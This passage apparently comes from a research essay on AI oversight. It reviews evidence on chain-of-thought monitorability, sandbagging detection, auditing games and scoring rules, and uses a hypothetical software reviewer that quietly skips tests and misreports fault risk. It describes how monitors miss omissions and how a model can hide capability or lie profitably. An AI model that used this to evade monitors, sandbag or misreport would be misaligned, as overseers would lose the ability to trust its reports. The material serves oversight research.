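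The evidence is encouraging for hidden tasks that a model must write out its reasoning to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the company's most capable widely released model, describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on a programming task. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that could read both the chain of thought and the model's actions always noticed the maths, though OpenAI had told it to look for irrelevant maths. If an AI instead leaves out a test it should have run, a monitor has no such text to find.

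### Four levels of necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may need to write to solve a task without needing to write about what the monitor is looking for. The paper distinguishes four levels of necessity, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What the model needs the writing for | Example of a model that cheats on a programming task |
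|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple |
| 1 | Reaching its answer | The task is hard, but the cheat is as easy as copying the expected test results into the program |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for | The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning at several points, but no step is mainly about it |
| 3 | A run of consecutive steps mainly about that property | The cheat itself takes long planning |

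To measure monitorability, Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult task with many details, removed one detail, and recorded how often the answer changed. In one task, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. If p₁ is the share of responses with the correct diagnosis when the detail is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, then at least a fraction

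$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct responses owe something to that detail. Let π be the share of correct responses whose chain of thought uses the detail in its reasoning. The monitorability score is

$$M=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

For example, suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. R is then 20%. If only 2% of the correct responses use the detail in their written reasoning, the score is 0.1. (R is a minimum because the detail may also influence answers that the model could have reached by another route.)

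The researchers also made the model answer without a chain of thought, to check that it needed one. They counted the chain as necessary only if the model's probability of giving the correct diagnosis without it was below 0.01. In those cases the chain couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had.

With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such correct answers. A field labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence, and both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also had low scores in a second medical task with 48 possible conditions.

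A further experiment tested whether these details affected the answer separately from the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the detail and found the point where the model had settled on its answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, left the chain unchanged and had the model answer again. If the detail acted separately, its full effect should have appeared, but only about 7% appeared for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore come through the written reasoning. This is evidence of a failure at level 2, because that reasoning didn't mention the detail.

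The tasks were benign, and a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis. The four models had at most 31 billion parameters, partly because the experiments took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The score also depends on the assumption that a model should mention any detail with a sizeable average effect, but such a detail might only have tipped many close decisions. Even so, the results show that a chain of thought the model needs to reach its answer can leave out something that regularly changes that answer.

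Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will work at level 3 if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on the thing being monitored. They think the experiments by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues were probably at that level, which would explain why monitors did well in them.

### What measurements of current models show

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) described chain-of-thought monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity, and listed how to measure it among the open questions. A few months later, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. On difficult questions, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at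 least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

Coverage was scored only on correct answers to hard questions, to avoid confusing poor reasoning with hidden reasoning. It therefore doesn't measure work that a model never began. A reviewer that skips the simulation and reports a 30% chance of a fault from past experience could get full marks for coverage, because its chain contains everything needed to arrive at 30%.

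Monitors perform worse when they have to identify what influenced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compares prompts that tell a model to act on a nudge and conceal it with prompts that include the nudge as a casual aside. In two of the four settings, monitors detected the influence of the aside 41 to 46 percentage points less often than the influence of the explicit instruction. Adding instructions that a developer might use to reduce bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5%, while the aside still influenced the answers. Tests that tell a model to hide something may therefore overestimate how well monitors would detect an influence that nobody told it to hide.

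When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed its concern largely to adversarial tests, but monitorability also fell in ordinary tests. OpenAI compared monitors that could read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Monitors got more information from Astra's actions than from its predecessor's, but less from its chain of thought and less from the two together.

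Most of the fall came from shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more chains that were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. But in a test using health questions, a patient's stated opinion still shifted Astra's answers, though the reasons in its chain seemed independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found something similar in much smaller models.

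Astra can also do more without writing. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written working, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, the range of tasks that require written reasoning has shrunk considerably in one model generation.

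Models have usually had little control over how they write their reasoning, which has made the text easier to trust. OpenAI tests this control by, for example, asking a model to avoid certain words in its chain of thought or to use only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Control still declines as the reasoning gets longer.

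Tests in which developers instruct or train models to evade monitors have had mixed results. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it has found no evidence of Astra hiding essential reasoning in unrelated text.

Future designs may produce even less readable reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which repeatedly run a calculation through the same layers. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no one could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

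### Deciding not to start an inquiry

The argument from necessity concerns work that a model carries out. The software reviewer might need thousands of tokens to run the simulation and interpret the output, but deciding not to run it may take almost no computation. The reviewer only has to recognise that the update will ship if the simulation isn't run and might not ship if it is. If training has given the reviewer a habit of avoiding such tests, it wouldn't need to consider the consequences each time.

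Such a reviewer would resemble the level 1 example in the table. It might need pages of reasoning to review the code but none to decide which test to leave out. If so, the argument from necessity gives the principal little assurance about omissions, even when the review as a whole is very hard.

This is an inference from work on other behaviour. Some of the closest evidence comes from studies of whether a model will call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two small reasoning models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier scored above 90% in all four combinations of model and test, where guessing would score 50%.

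The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to discourage tool use. At the strongest setting, the models dropped between 11% and 58% of the tool calls they would otherwise have made. When an alteration changed a decision, in either direction, the model often argued for the new decision in its chain of thought. In one case, a model had no tool for playing music and had correctly declined to play a song. After the researchers altered its activity to encourage tool use, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100 instead.

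Two other studies also find the decision to call a tool inside the network. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that classifiers could predict this decision from internal activity in nearly every model tested. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-8B, the difference between a request to do something and a request to analyse something is detectable in the earliest layers, and a preference for calling a tool emerges in the later ones. The decision can therefore form within a single forward pass.

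These studies don't show that a model can strategically skip an inquiry without writing out its reasoning, because none of the models had a reason of its own to avoid the tool. A classifier may also succeed partly by recognising an obvious feature of the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool.

In one experiment, however, a model did need written reasoning to decide to do nothing. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time without written reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. Its decision also became readable from its internal activity only while it was reasoning.

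But a choice that once needed written reasoning can stop needing it after training. Mendi and Bent trained a version of the same model to give its decision directly. Without writing any reasoning, it stayed silent at most of the right moments and made better decisions overall than the original model did with reasoning. Its decision was readable as soon as it had read the conversation.

The necessity argument should help more when it is hard to work out which inquiry to avoid. For example, when the update starts with a 50% chance of a fault, the selective reviewer has to run just enough tests to get the principal to ship. That takes some calculation, which might appear in the chain of thought. But the calculation is short, and a model that can solve half-hour maths problems without writing out its reasoning could probably do it the same way.

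A direct test could use the two charities described earlier, one of which the reviewer prefers. Suppose the reviewer skips the simulation in 60% of reviews when the release would benefit its preferred charity, and in 30% when it would benefit the other. Then at least half of the skips in the first group were influenced by which charity would benefit. If the reviewer acknowledges this influence in its chain of thought in only 5% of all skips in that group, the monitorability score is 0.1 (5% divided by 50%).

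The tester would then repeat the reviews without written reasoning, making sure that the model didn't reason in its replies or tool calls instead. If the skip rate still depended on the charity, the model wouldn't need written reasoning to choose selectively. If the difference disappeared, and the original chains usually mentioned the charity, the inference would be wrong for that model. The tester could also make it harder, in steps, to work out which test threatened the release. If the necessity argument applies to omissions, the chains should mention the motive more often as this gets harder.

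The tester would have to compare the two charities rather than use the 0.01 threshold from the diagnosis experiments. A model that has to answer at once can't run a simulation first, whatever its motive.

### What a monitor can do about an omission

A monitor has the best chance of catching the model when the model states its decision. If the reviewer writes, "The simulation might find a fault and block the release, so I'll leave it out," the monitor can flag the sentence, and the principal can order the simulation before shipping. Jang and colleagues' altered models often stated their plans to underperform this openly.

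A model may also give a more acceptable reason for skipping a simulation, such as "The simulation would take too long." The monitor can check how much time was available and whether the reviewer ran the same simulation on other updates, and can investigate further if the excuse is false. Even if the excuse is true, the reviewer might have skipped the simulation with enough time to run it.

Often the chain of thought will leave out an investigation without explaining why. The reviewer reads the changes, runs some quick checks and reports a 30% chance of a fault, but never mentions the simulation. It may have avoided the simulation, forgotten it or never thought of it. The omission can also depend on the available tools. In one experiment in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Qwen3-8B responded to requests for a review by calling a tool 4% of the time when it could only write files,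 and every time when it had a tool for submitting reviews.

A monitor can notice a gap only if it has some idea of what should be there, perhaps from a list of required checks or from similar reviews. It can then ask for the simulation or refer the case for tests that alter or rerun the model, but it has no grounds for accusing the reviewer of a motive. It should also check that it has the whole text. Outside evaluators may see only summaries of a model's reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing on some long tasks.

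Treating every gap as suspicious would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 reviews each omit 20 checks that someone might have wanted, and 20 of these 20,000 omissions are selective. A monitor that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 220 alarms, and only about one in 11 would be correct.

Most omissions are reasonable, as when a loyal reviewer skips a simulation that isn't worth running. If the reviewer writes down the figures behind that decision, the monitor can check them and should accept the decision if they are right. If it doesn't, its chain of thought has the same gap as a selective reviewer's. Requiring reviewers to explain every important check they skip would give the monitor more to examine. It could also change what the reviewers do, since Mendi and Bent found that the same model made very different decisions with and without written reasoning.

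## Testing for reasoning that did not happen

If a monitor finds no sign of the simulation in a reviewer's chain of thought or actions, that shows only that the reviewer didn't run it. To show that the reviewer avoided the simulation to serve its own goals, a tester needs evidence that it could have run the simulation and would have done so under other conditions, for example if a failed test had served those goals. Even a complete record of one review can't settle either claim, because both are about reviews that never took place, so the tester has to produce other runs.

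Instructing the reviewer to run the simulation may show that it can. But a loyal reviewer that had judged the simulation too expensive would also follow the instruction, so compliance doesn't show why the reviewer skipped it. Changing who benefits from a release can show whether the consequences influence the choice. If the reviewer skips the simulation every time, the comparison shows no difference, possibly because the reviewer can't run a simulation or has a fixed habit of avoiding one.

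### What behaviour alone can establish

Mahran's proof that exact imitation of a weaker model leaves no trace in behaviour, published as a preprint in October 2026, is part of a wider theory of what evaluators can establish. The theory treats an agent as a perception P followed by a response E. Its one axiom is that the agent's reply β to an input s depends only on what the agent perceives of it:

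$$\beta(s)=E\big(P(s)\big)$$

An agent must therefore give the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart. Grouping such inputs divides all possible inputs into cells, which form the agent's partition. The evaluator is an agent too, so its verdicts can't depend on differences it doesn't perceive.

Passing an evaluator's test can show that a model is able to draw every distinction the evaluator draws, but not that it can draw no others. If the model misses one of the evaluator's distinctions, it must give the same reply to two inputs that need different replies, so it fails on at least one of them if the evaluator tries both. But a model that draws extra distinctions can ignore them and reply as if it drew only the evaluator's.

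Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each containing the two solutions with the same answer. The judge sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the one it sent. The table shows how three models do, and what changes when a second monitor checks whether the reasoning is valid.

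| Model | Judge reads only the answer | Second monitor also checks the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning, but always replies with valid reasoning and the same answer | Passes all 20 | Fails the 10 flawed solutions |
| Reads only answers, and replies in the same way | Passes all 20 | Fails the 10 flawed solutions |
| Reads only answers, and misreads 8 as 3 | Fails on 3 or 8 | Fails |

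A tester who treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the model that misreads 8 and clear the model that is concealing something.

Mahran proves that adding a monitor helps if and only if it distinguishes at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing monitors can tell apart, so a second copy of the same judge adds nothing. Adding the monitor that checks the reasoning increases the number of cells from 10 to 20. A model that reads the reasoning and cooperates can now prove that it does. But the first two rows of the table still match, because the concealing model behaves like one that can't read the reasoning.

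Imitating a weaker model normally takes some skill, because the imitator has to know which mistakes the weaker model would make. A reviewer that chooses to skip a simulation may have an easier task. It has no mistakes to fake, because it reports the same 30% chance of a fault as a reviewer that was unable to run the simulation.

Another result applies when a model controls one source of information, such as its chain of thought. If the evaluator checks that source against others the model can't affect, the model can hide only what all the others miss. For example, an independent log of commands would expose a false claim to have run the simulation, but it wouldn't show why the reviewer left the simulation out.

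The theory comes from one author and includes no new experiments. It concerns discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input would pass the judge's test but couldn't solve any problems. The theory also assumes that agents remember nothing between tests and that perception is exact, whereas real perception is noisy. Finding every distinction a model misses would require trying every input, which is infeasible.

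Random replies also weaken the result on failure. Suppose a model confuses two inputs and replies at random, with a chance λ that its reply suits the first. Its chance of passing on both is at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than a quarter. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4<sup>−m</sup>, which the evaluator can make as small as needed by increasing m.

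The proof about imitation also shows only that a stronger model could in principle behave like a weaker one, not that it could work out how or would try to. Real imitations may contain errors, which more varied tests could find. The proof covers only a model whose weights stay the same, so a tester who alters them may learn things that could not be learned from the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Restarting the reasoning

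The least invasive test reruns part of the model's own work. In resampling, the tester keeps the chain of thought up to a chosen sentence, deletes the rest, and has the model continue from there many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this to measure how much a sentence S<sub>i</sub> affects the final answer:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

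A is the final answer when the original sentence is kept. A′ is the final answer when the model writes a replacement T<sub>i</sub> with a different meaning. D<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero when they are the same.

Suppose the reviewer wrote, "The quick checks passed, so I'll write the report." The tester deletes that sentence and everything after it, then generates 100 continuations. If the reviewer runs the simulation in 40 of them, it is able to run one and might have done so the first time. If it never runs the simulation, it would probably do so less than 3% of the time, but the tester can't tell whether it is unable to or chooses not to.

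Resampling can also test an excuse. If the reviewer wrote that the simulation would take too long, the tester can delete that sentence and see whether the reviewer now runs the simulation. A single deletion may not be enough, because *Thought Branches* reports that models often bring a removed idea back later in their reasoning. The paper counts how many times the tester must intervene to keep the idea out, and measures a sentence's effect when its content is absent from the whole chain of reasoning. If the reviewer never mentions the time and still skips the simulation, the time probably wasn't the reason.

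Replacement sentences may also differ too little from the originals to be informative. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that models usually replaced a sentence of calculation, or one expressing uncertainty, with another of the same type. Replacements for planning sentences varied more, which helps here because choosing the next check is a kind of planning. But if the reviewer decided to skip the simulation before it wrote anything, even replacing the first sentence may come too late to change that decision.

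### Forcing the model to continue

If a model may have stopped reasoning too soon, the tester can try to make it continue. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method called budget forcing, which sets a minimum length for the reasoning. When the model is about to stop before that minimum, the software blocks the end marker and adds a word such as "Wait", which encourages the model to check its answer or try another approach.

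Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) repeatedly restarted a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on math competition problems. As the model's average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, its accuracy fell steadily. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), budget forcing made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower the performance of a 70-billion-parameter one.

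The models in these experiments had no known reason to underperform. An honest model may therefore gain nothing from being made to continue, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that the reviewer had done all it could. A large improvement would show that it had stopped too soon, but the cause could be a bad stopping habit rather than a strategy.

Forced continuation also makes the model work longer without determining what it works on. In one example in *The Markovian Thinker*, two forced restarts led back to the same correct solution. A reviewer told to wait might likewise repeat its quick checks. The tester could instead add "Now I'll run the simulation", but because the tester chose that step, the result would show only whether the reviewer can run a simulation, not whether it would have chosen to.

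### Disturbing the network

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that random changes to a model's weights should damage its performance if it is already doing its best. If the model is underperforming on purpose, some changes may disrupt the underperformance before they disrupt the ability.

They add random noise at 100 strengths, repeat this with five sets of random draws, and test every altered version. The improvement ratio is

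$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}$$

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any altered version. Since m is the best of about 500 scores, even an honest model can get a ratio slightly above 1 by luck.

When Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. On school science questions, for example, noise multiplied Mistral-7B's score by 1.07 when the model was told to do its best and by 2.44 when it was told to do badly. Noise multiplied Phi-3-medium's score by 10.3 when it was told to do badly on the same questions, so its score without noise must have been below 10%.

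The most realistic case was Mistral Large. The prompt told it to do its best, but it then read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It solved 20 of 30 problems. Two of the altered versions solved all 30, and their chains of thought no longer mentioned the note. When the note warned against doing badly, the ratio was only about 1.08. Mahran notes that removing a short phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance, so the behaviour depended on a small cue.

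Noise also worked on two password-locked models, which researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models' ratios were 5.0 and 3.1. The method was much less informative in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The average ratio there was 1.094 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much that a tester could learn little from a single one. Results were also mixed for the models that Jang and colleagues had trained to resist reinforcement learning.

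The method may be especially weak at detecting skipped investigations. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities. If noise removed both the reviewer's aversion to simulations and its ability to set one up, the tester would see no improvement. Running hundreds of altered versions through a long investigation would also be expensive. Noise might also make the reviewer choose its checks more randomly, so that it sometimes ran the simulation even though it had never been avoiding it.

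In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead switch off selected attention heads, which are components of a model that move information between positions in a text. The researchers gave four models 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded which heads were active together and used the honest answers to sort the heads into groups.

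Connections within these groups weakened when the models underperformed, under all four grouping methods the researchers used. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and lowered accuracy on the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage points.

To find those heads, a tester must already have a condition in which the model answers honestly to compare with the suspicious one. The models also answered immediately, without writing out their reasoning, so the experiment was about suppressed answers. Nobody has shown that a similar change would make a model start an investigation it had skipped.

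### The auditing games

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locked models to test ways of recovering hidden abilities. Training on high-quality examples could restore even abilities locked with a different password, but training was less reliable without such examples.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether such methods could also identify which models were sandbagging. They split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and the blue team had to identify those two. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' responses, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also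 train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model.

| Model | How the red team prepared it | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging: imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging: underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign: overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign: sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
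| Yew | Benign: a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five correctly in phase one and two in phase two. It had a reason to exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one. The team did better in an earlier practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones.

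Cedar came close to the exact imitation in Mahran's theorem. The red team had trained it to match the probabilities that a real weaker model gave each possible next word, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its responses. In phase one the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Yew, by contrast, really was weak, but the blue team expected more of a model that size and found its repeated mistakes suspicious.

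Prompting misled the blue team too. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting large improvements only from sandbagging models. But irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the benign models' scores by as much or more.

The blue team also used deception probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's internal activity during honest statements from its activity during dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. They also failed to detect Oak's underperformance. The red team had expected probes to work less well on tasks where a model takes actions, because a model can do badly at those without stating anything false. On noughts and crosses, the probes even tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. A reviewer could also skip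 a software test without saying anything it believes to be false.

### One good example

Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This raised Cedar's score on every task above what it achieved with its password. The blue team did not have time to train Oak this way on hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single example raised its score on them by about 35 percentage points.

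Training Cedar on examples of one task usually improved it on others, because it underperformed broadly. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and examples of other tasks barely improved its hacking. The blue team took this as a sign that Oak was benign and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%. Similarly, training a software reviewer on good examples of code reading might not make it run simulations.

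Training also raised the scores of benign models, in some cases because it taught them something new. Several models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to almost 100% after one example. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Baobab gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions, and the weak reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning questions. One transcript can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, so these gains probably came from abilities the models had not been using well.

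Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain can overstate how much it was holding back. Oak's password raised its score on hacking challenges by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point gain came from something other than undoing the lock.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on smaller models, found similar problems. Probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmlessly trained models, and training on good examples recovered none of the lost performance when those examples lacked the cue that triggered the underperformance.

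Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend training on examples of the task itself. Their results come from ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. They also warn that models with a trained-in lock may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and that people may be unable to write ideal examples for open-ended work such as research.

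### From recovered ability to intent

Suppose that after training on one good example, the software reviewer starts running the simulation and finds faults it used to miss. There are several possible reasons it didn't run the simulation before.

| Why the reviewer used to skip the simulation | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| It didn't know how to run one | It copies the example but fails when an update needs a different simulation |
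| It never thought of running one | A neutral list of available checks is enough to make it run one |
| It judged that the result wasn't worth the time | It runs the simulation when given more time, whoever benefits from a release |
| It was avoiding a result that could block the release | It skips the simulation more often when a release would benefit the charity it prefers |

The recovered ability is evidence mainly against the first explanation, and even there the tester must rule out that training taught the skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally distinguishes training that brings out a latent ability from training that teaches a new one. Better measurements of this kind would help the tester judge what the reviewer could have done, but not which of the other three explanations is right, because the reviewer had the ability in all three.

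In the auditing games, the researchers could use the password to prove that Cedar had the ability and was withholding it. But they had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and they say it may have been acting only by reflex, without understanding that it was underperforming or having a reason to do so. Even a confirmed case of hidden ability may therefore not involve a strategy.

The tester should vary the consequences before training the reviewer on good examples, or keep a copy of the original weights, because the training may remove the habit that the tester wants to explain. If the reviewer now always runs the simulation, the tester can't use it to find out whether the charities used to influence it.

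## Rewarding an agent for finding out

A principal may not need to know why a reviewer skipped a test if she can make running it worthwhile for him. One way is to pay for forecasts using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what he believes.

Suppose the principal fines the reviewer k times the squared error of its forecast, where k is a weight she chooses. Because the Brier score is proper, an honest forecast gives the reviewer the lowest expected fine, whatever the value of k.

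The weight does affect whether an honest forecaster learns anything. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. If the research costs the analyst more than it adds to his expected payment, he does none and truthfully reports what everyone already knew. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with a forecaster who can flip a coin as many times as he likes, at a cost, before forecasting. He does best by reporting his belief under every proper rule, but the number of flips he makes depends on the rule.

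### How large the reward must be

An honest forecaster who believes p expects a fine of k·p(1 − p). A perfect test reduces this to zero, so the agent investigates only if

$$k\,p(1-p)\;>\;c+\Delta B$$

where c is what the test costs the agent and ΔB is what the agent loses because the result may change the principal's decision.

In the software review with a 30% chance of a fault, the test reduces the expected fine by 0.21k. The test is free, but running it reduces the reviewer's expected gain from releases by 0.3. The reviewer therefore benefits from testing only if k exceeds 0.3/0.21, or about 1.43. This means the largest possible fine must be nearly one and a half times the gain of 1 from each release. If k is smaller, the reviewer keeps skipping the test and honestly reporting a 30% chance of a fault.

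A slightly higher weight k may be necessary if the reviewer can choose among several tests. Suppose another free check can prove about 36% of sound updates safe but leaves all other updates undecided. It clears a quarter of all updates, and the rest then have a 40% chance of a fault, which is just low enough for the principal to ship them. The reviewer's expected fine falls from 0.21k to 0.18k, and no releases are lost. At k = 1.5, the reviewer would choose this check over the perfect test, and the principal would still ship every faulty update. The reviewer prefers the perfect test only when k exceeds about 1.67.

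These figures assume that the reviewer reports honestly. If it finds a fault and is willing to lie, it can say "40%", get the update shipped and take a penalty of 0.36k. Lying is worthwhile unless k exceeds about 2.78. The Brier score is proper, so honesty is the best strategy for a reviewer that cares only about its score, but this one also cares about whether the update ships.

### Rules designed to reward effort

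The principal can change the shape of the scoring rule instead of increasing the payments. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that most rewards a forecaster for effort when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the principal could create an incentive of any size by multiplying the payments.

Li and colleagues prove that the best rule for a yes-or-no question works like a bet at odds that are fair to someone who knows only the starting probability. In the software review, a reviewer that puts the chance of a fault above 30% would receive 1 if the update is faulty and nothing if it is sound. A reviewer that puts it below 30% would receive 3/7 if the update is sound and nothing if it is faulty. Either bet is worth 0.3 on average without the test. A reviewer that runs the test always picks the winning bet and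 expects 0.6, so the test adds 0.3, compared with 0.21 under a quadratic rule with the same range of payments. They call the rule V-shaped because a plot of the expected payment against the forecaster's belief forms a V with its point at the starting probability.

The principal needs to know that starting probability to set the odds, but not the test's accuracy. If she knows neither, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues show that when the best rule would add g to the expected payment, the quadratic rule adds at least g², and that no rule chosen without knowing the starting probability or the test's accuracy can guarantee more than a constant multiple of g².

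The V-shaped rule has a weakness when the forecaster cares about the decision, because it gives the same reward for a forecast of 31% as for one of 100%. A reviewer that found a fault could forecast 35%, earn the full reward and still get the update shipped.

The principal could instead give the reviewer a share w of her own payoff, so it receives 2w for a sound release, loses 3w for a faulty one and gets nothing for a rejection. This is also a proper rule, because an accurate report leads her to the decision with the highest expected payoff. The test is worth 0.9 to her and therefore 0.9w to the reviewer, which will run the test if w is more than a third. The table compares the rules by the gap each needs between its highest and lowest payments.

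| Rule | Gap needed for an honest reviewer to run the perfect test | Gap needed if the reviewer might also lie |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1.43 | 2.78 |
| V-shaped at 30% | 1.00 | No gap is large enough |
| Share of the principal's payoff | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Li and colleagues show that when a forecaster is rewarded for several questions at once, adding up separate scores for each question can greatly weaken the incentive to make an effort. Letting the forecaster investigate every question and then choose which one is scored can work much better. But their model treats effort as a single decision that covers all the questions, whereas a selective reviewer could investigate only the harmless ones and choose one of those.

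*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) models an agent that decides separately whether to work on each task. In this model, if working on a task has a one in ten chance of revealing the answer, the range of payments must be at least 20 times what the work costs the agent. Inquiries that usually find nothing are therefore expensive to encourage.

An analyst's attitude to risk also affects whether he reports honestly. In an example from Liu and Saona, a quadratic rule pays an analyst up to 100, and he believes a project has a 75% chance of success. If he reports 75%, he receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 50%, he receives 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious analyst would prefer. For a particular model of risk aversion, Liu and Saona derive rules that restore honest reporting and reward research as strongly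 as possible. With two outcomes, the best rule still changes at the starting probability, but the principal must know how risk-averse the analyst is.

### Calibration rewards for language models

These theories treat the score as income that the agent wants. In reinforcement learning, a score can shape a language model's behaviour whether or not the model values it. As with exploration hacking, though, the score can't reinforce a test that the model never tries.

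Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with their confidence in it. The reward was

$$R=C-(q-C)^2$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. They prove that a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct.

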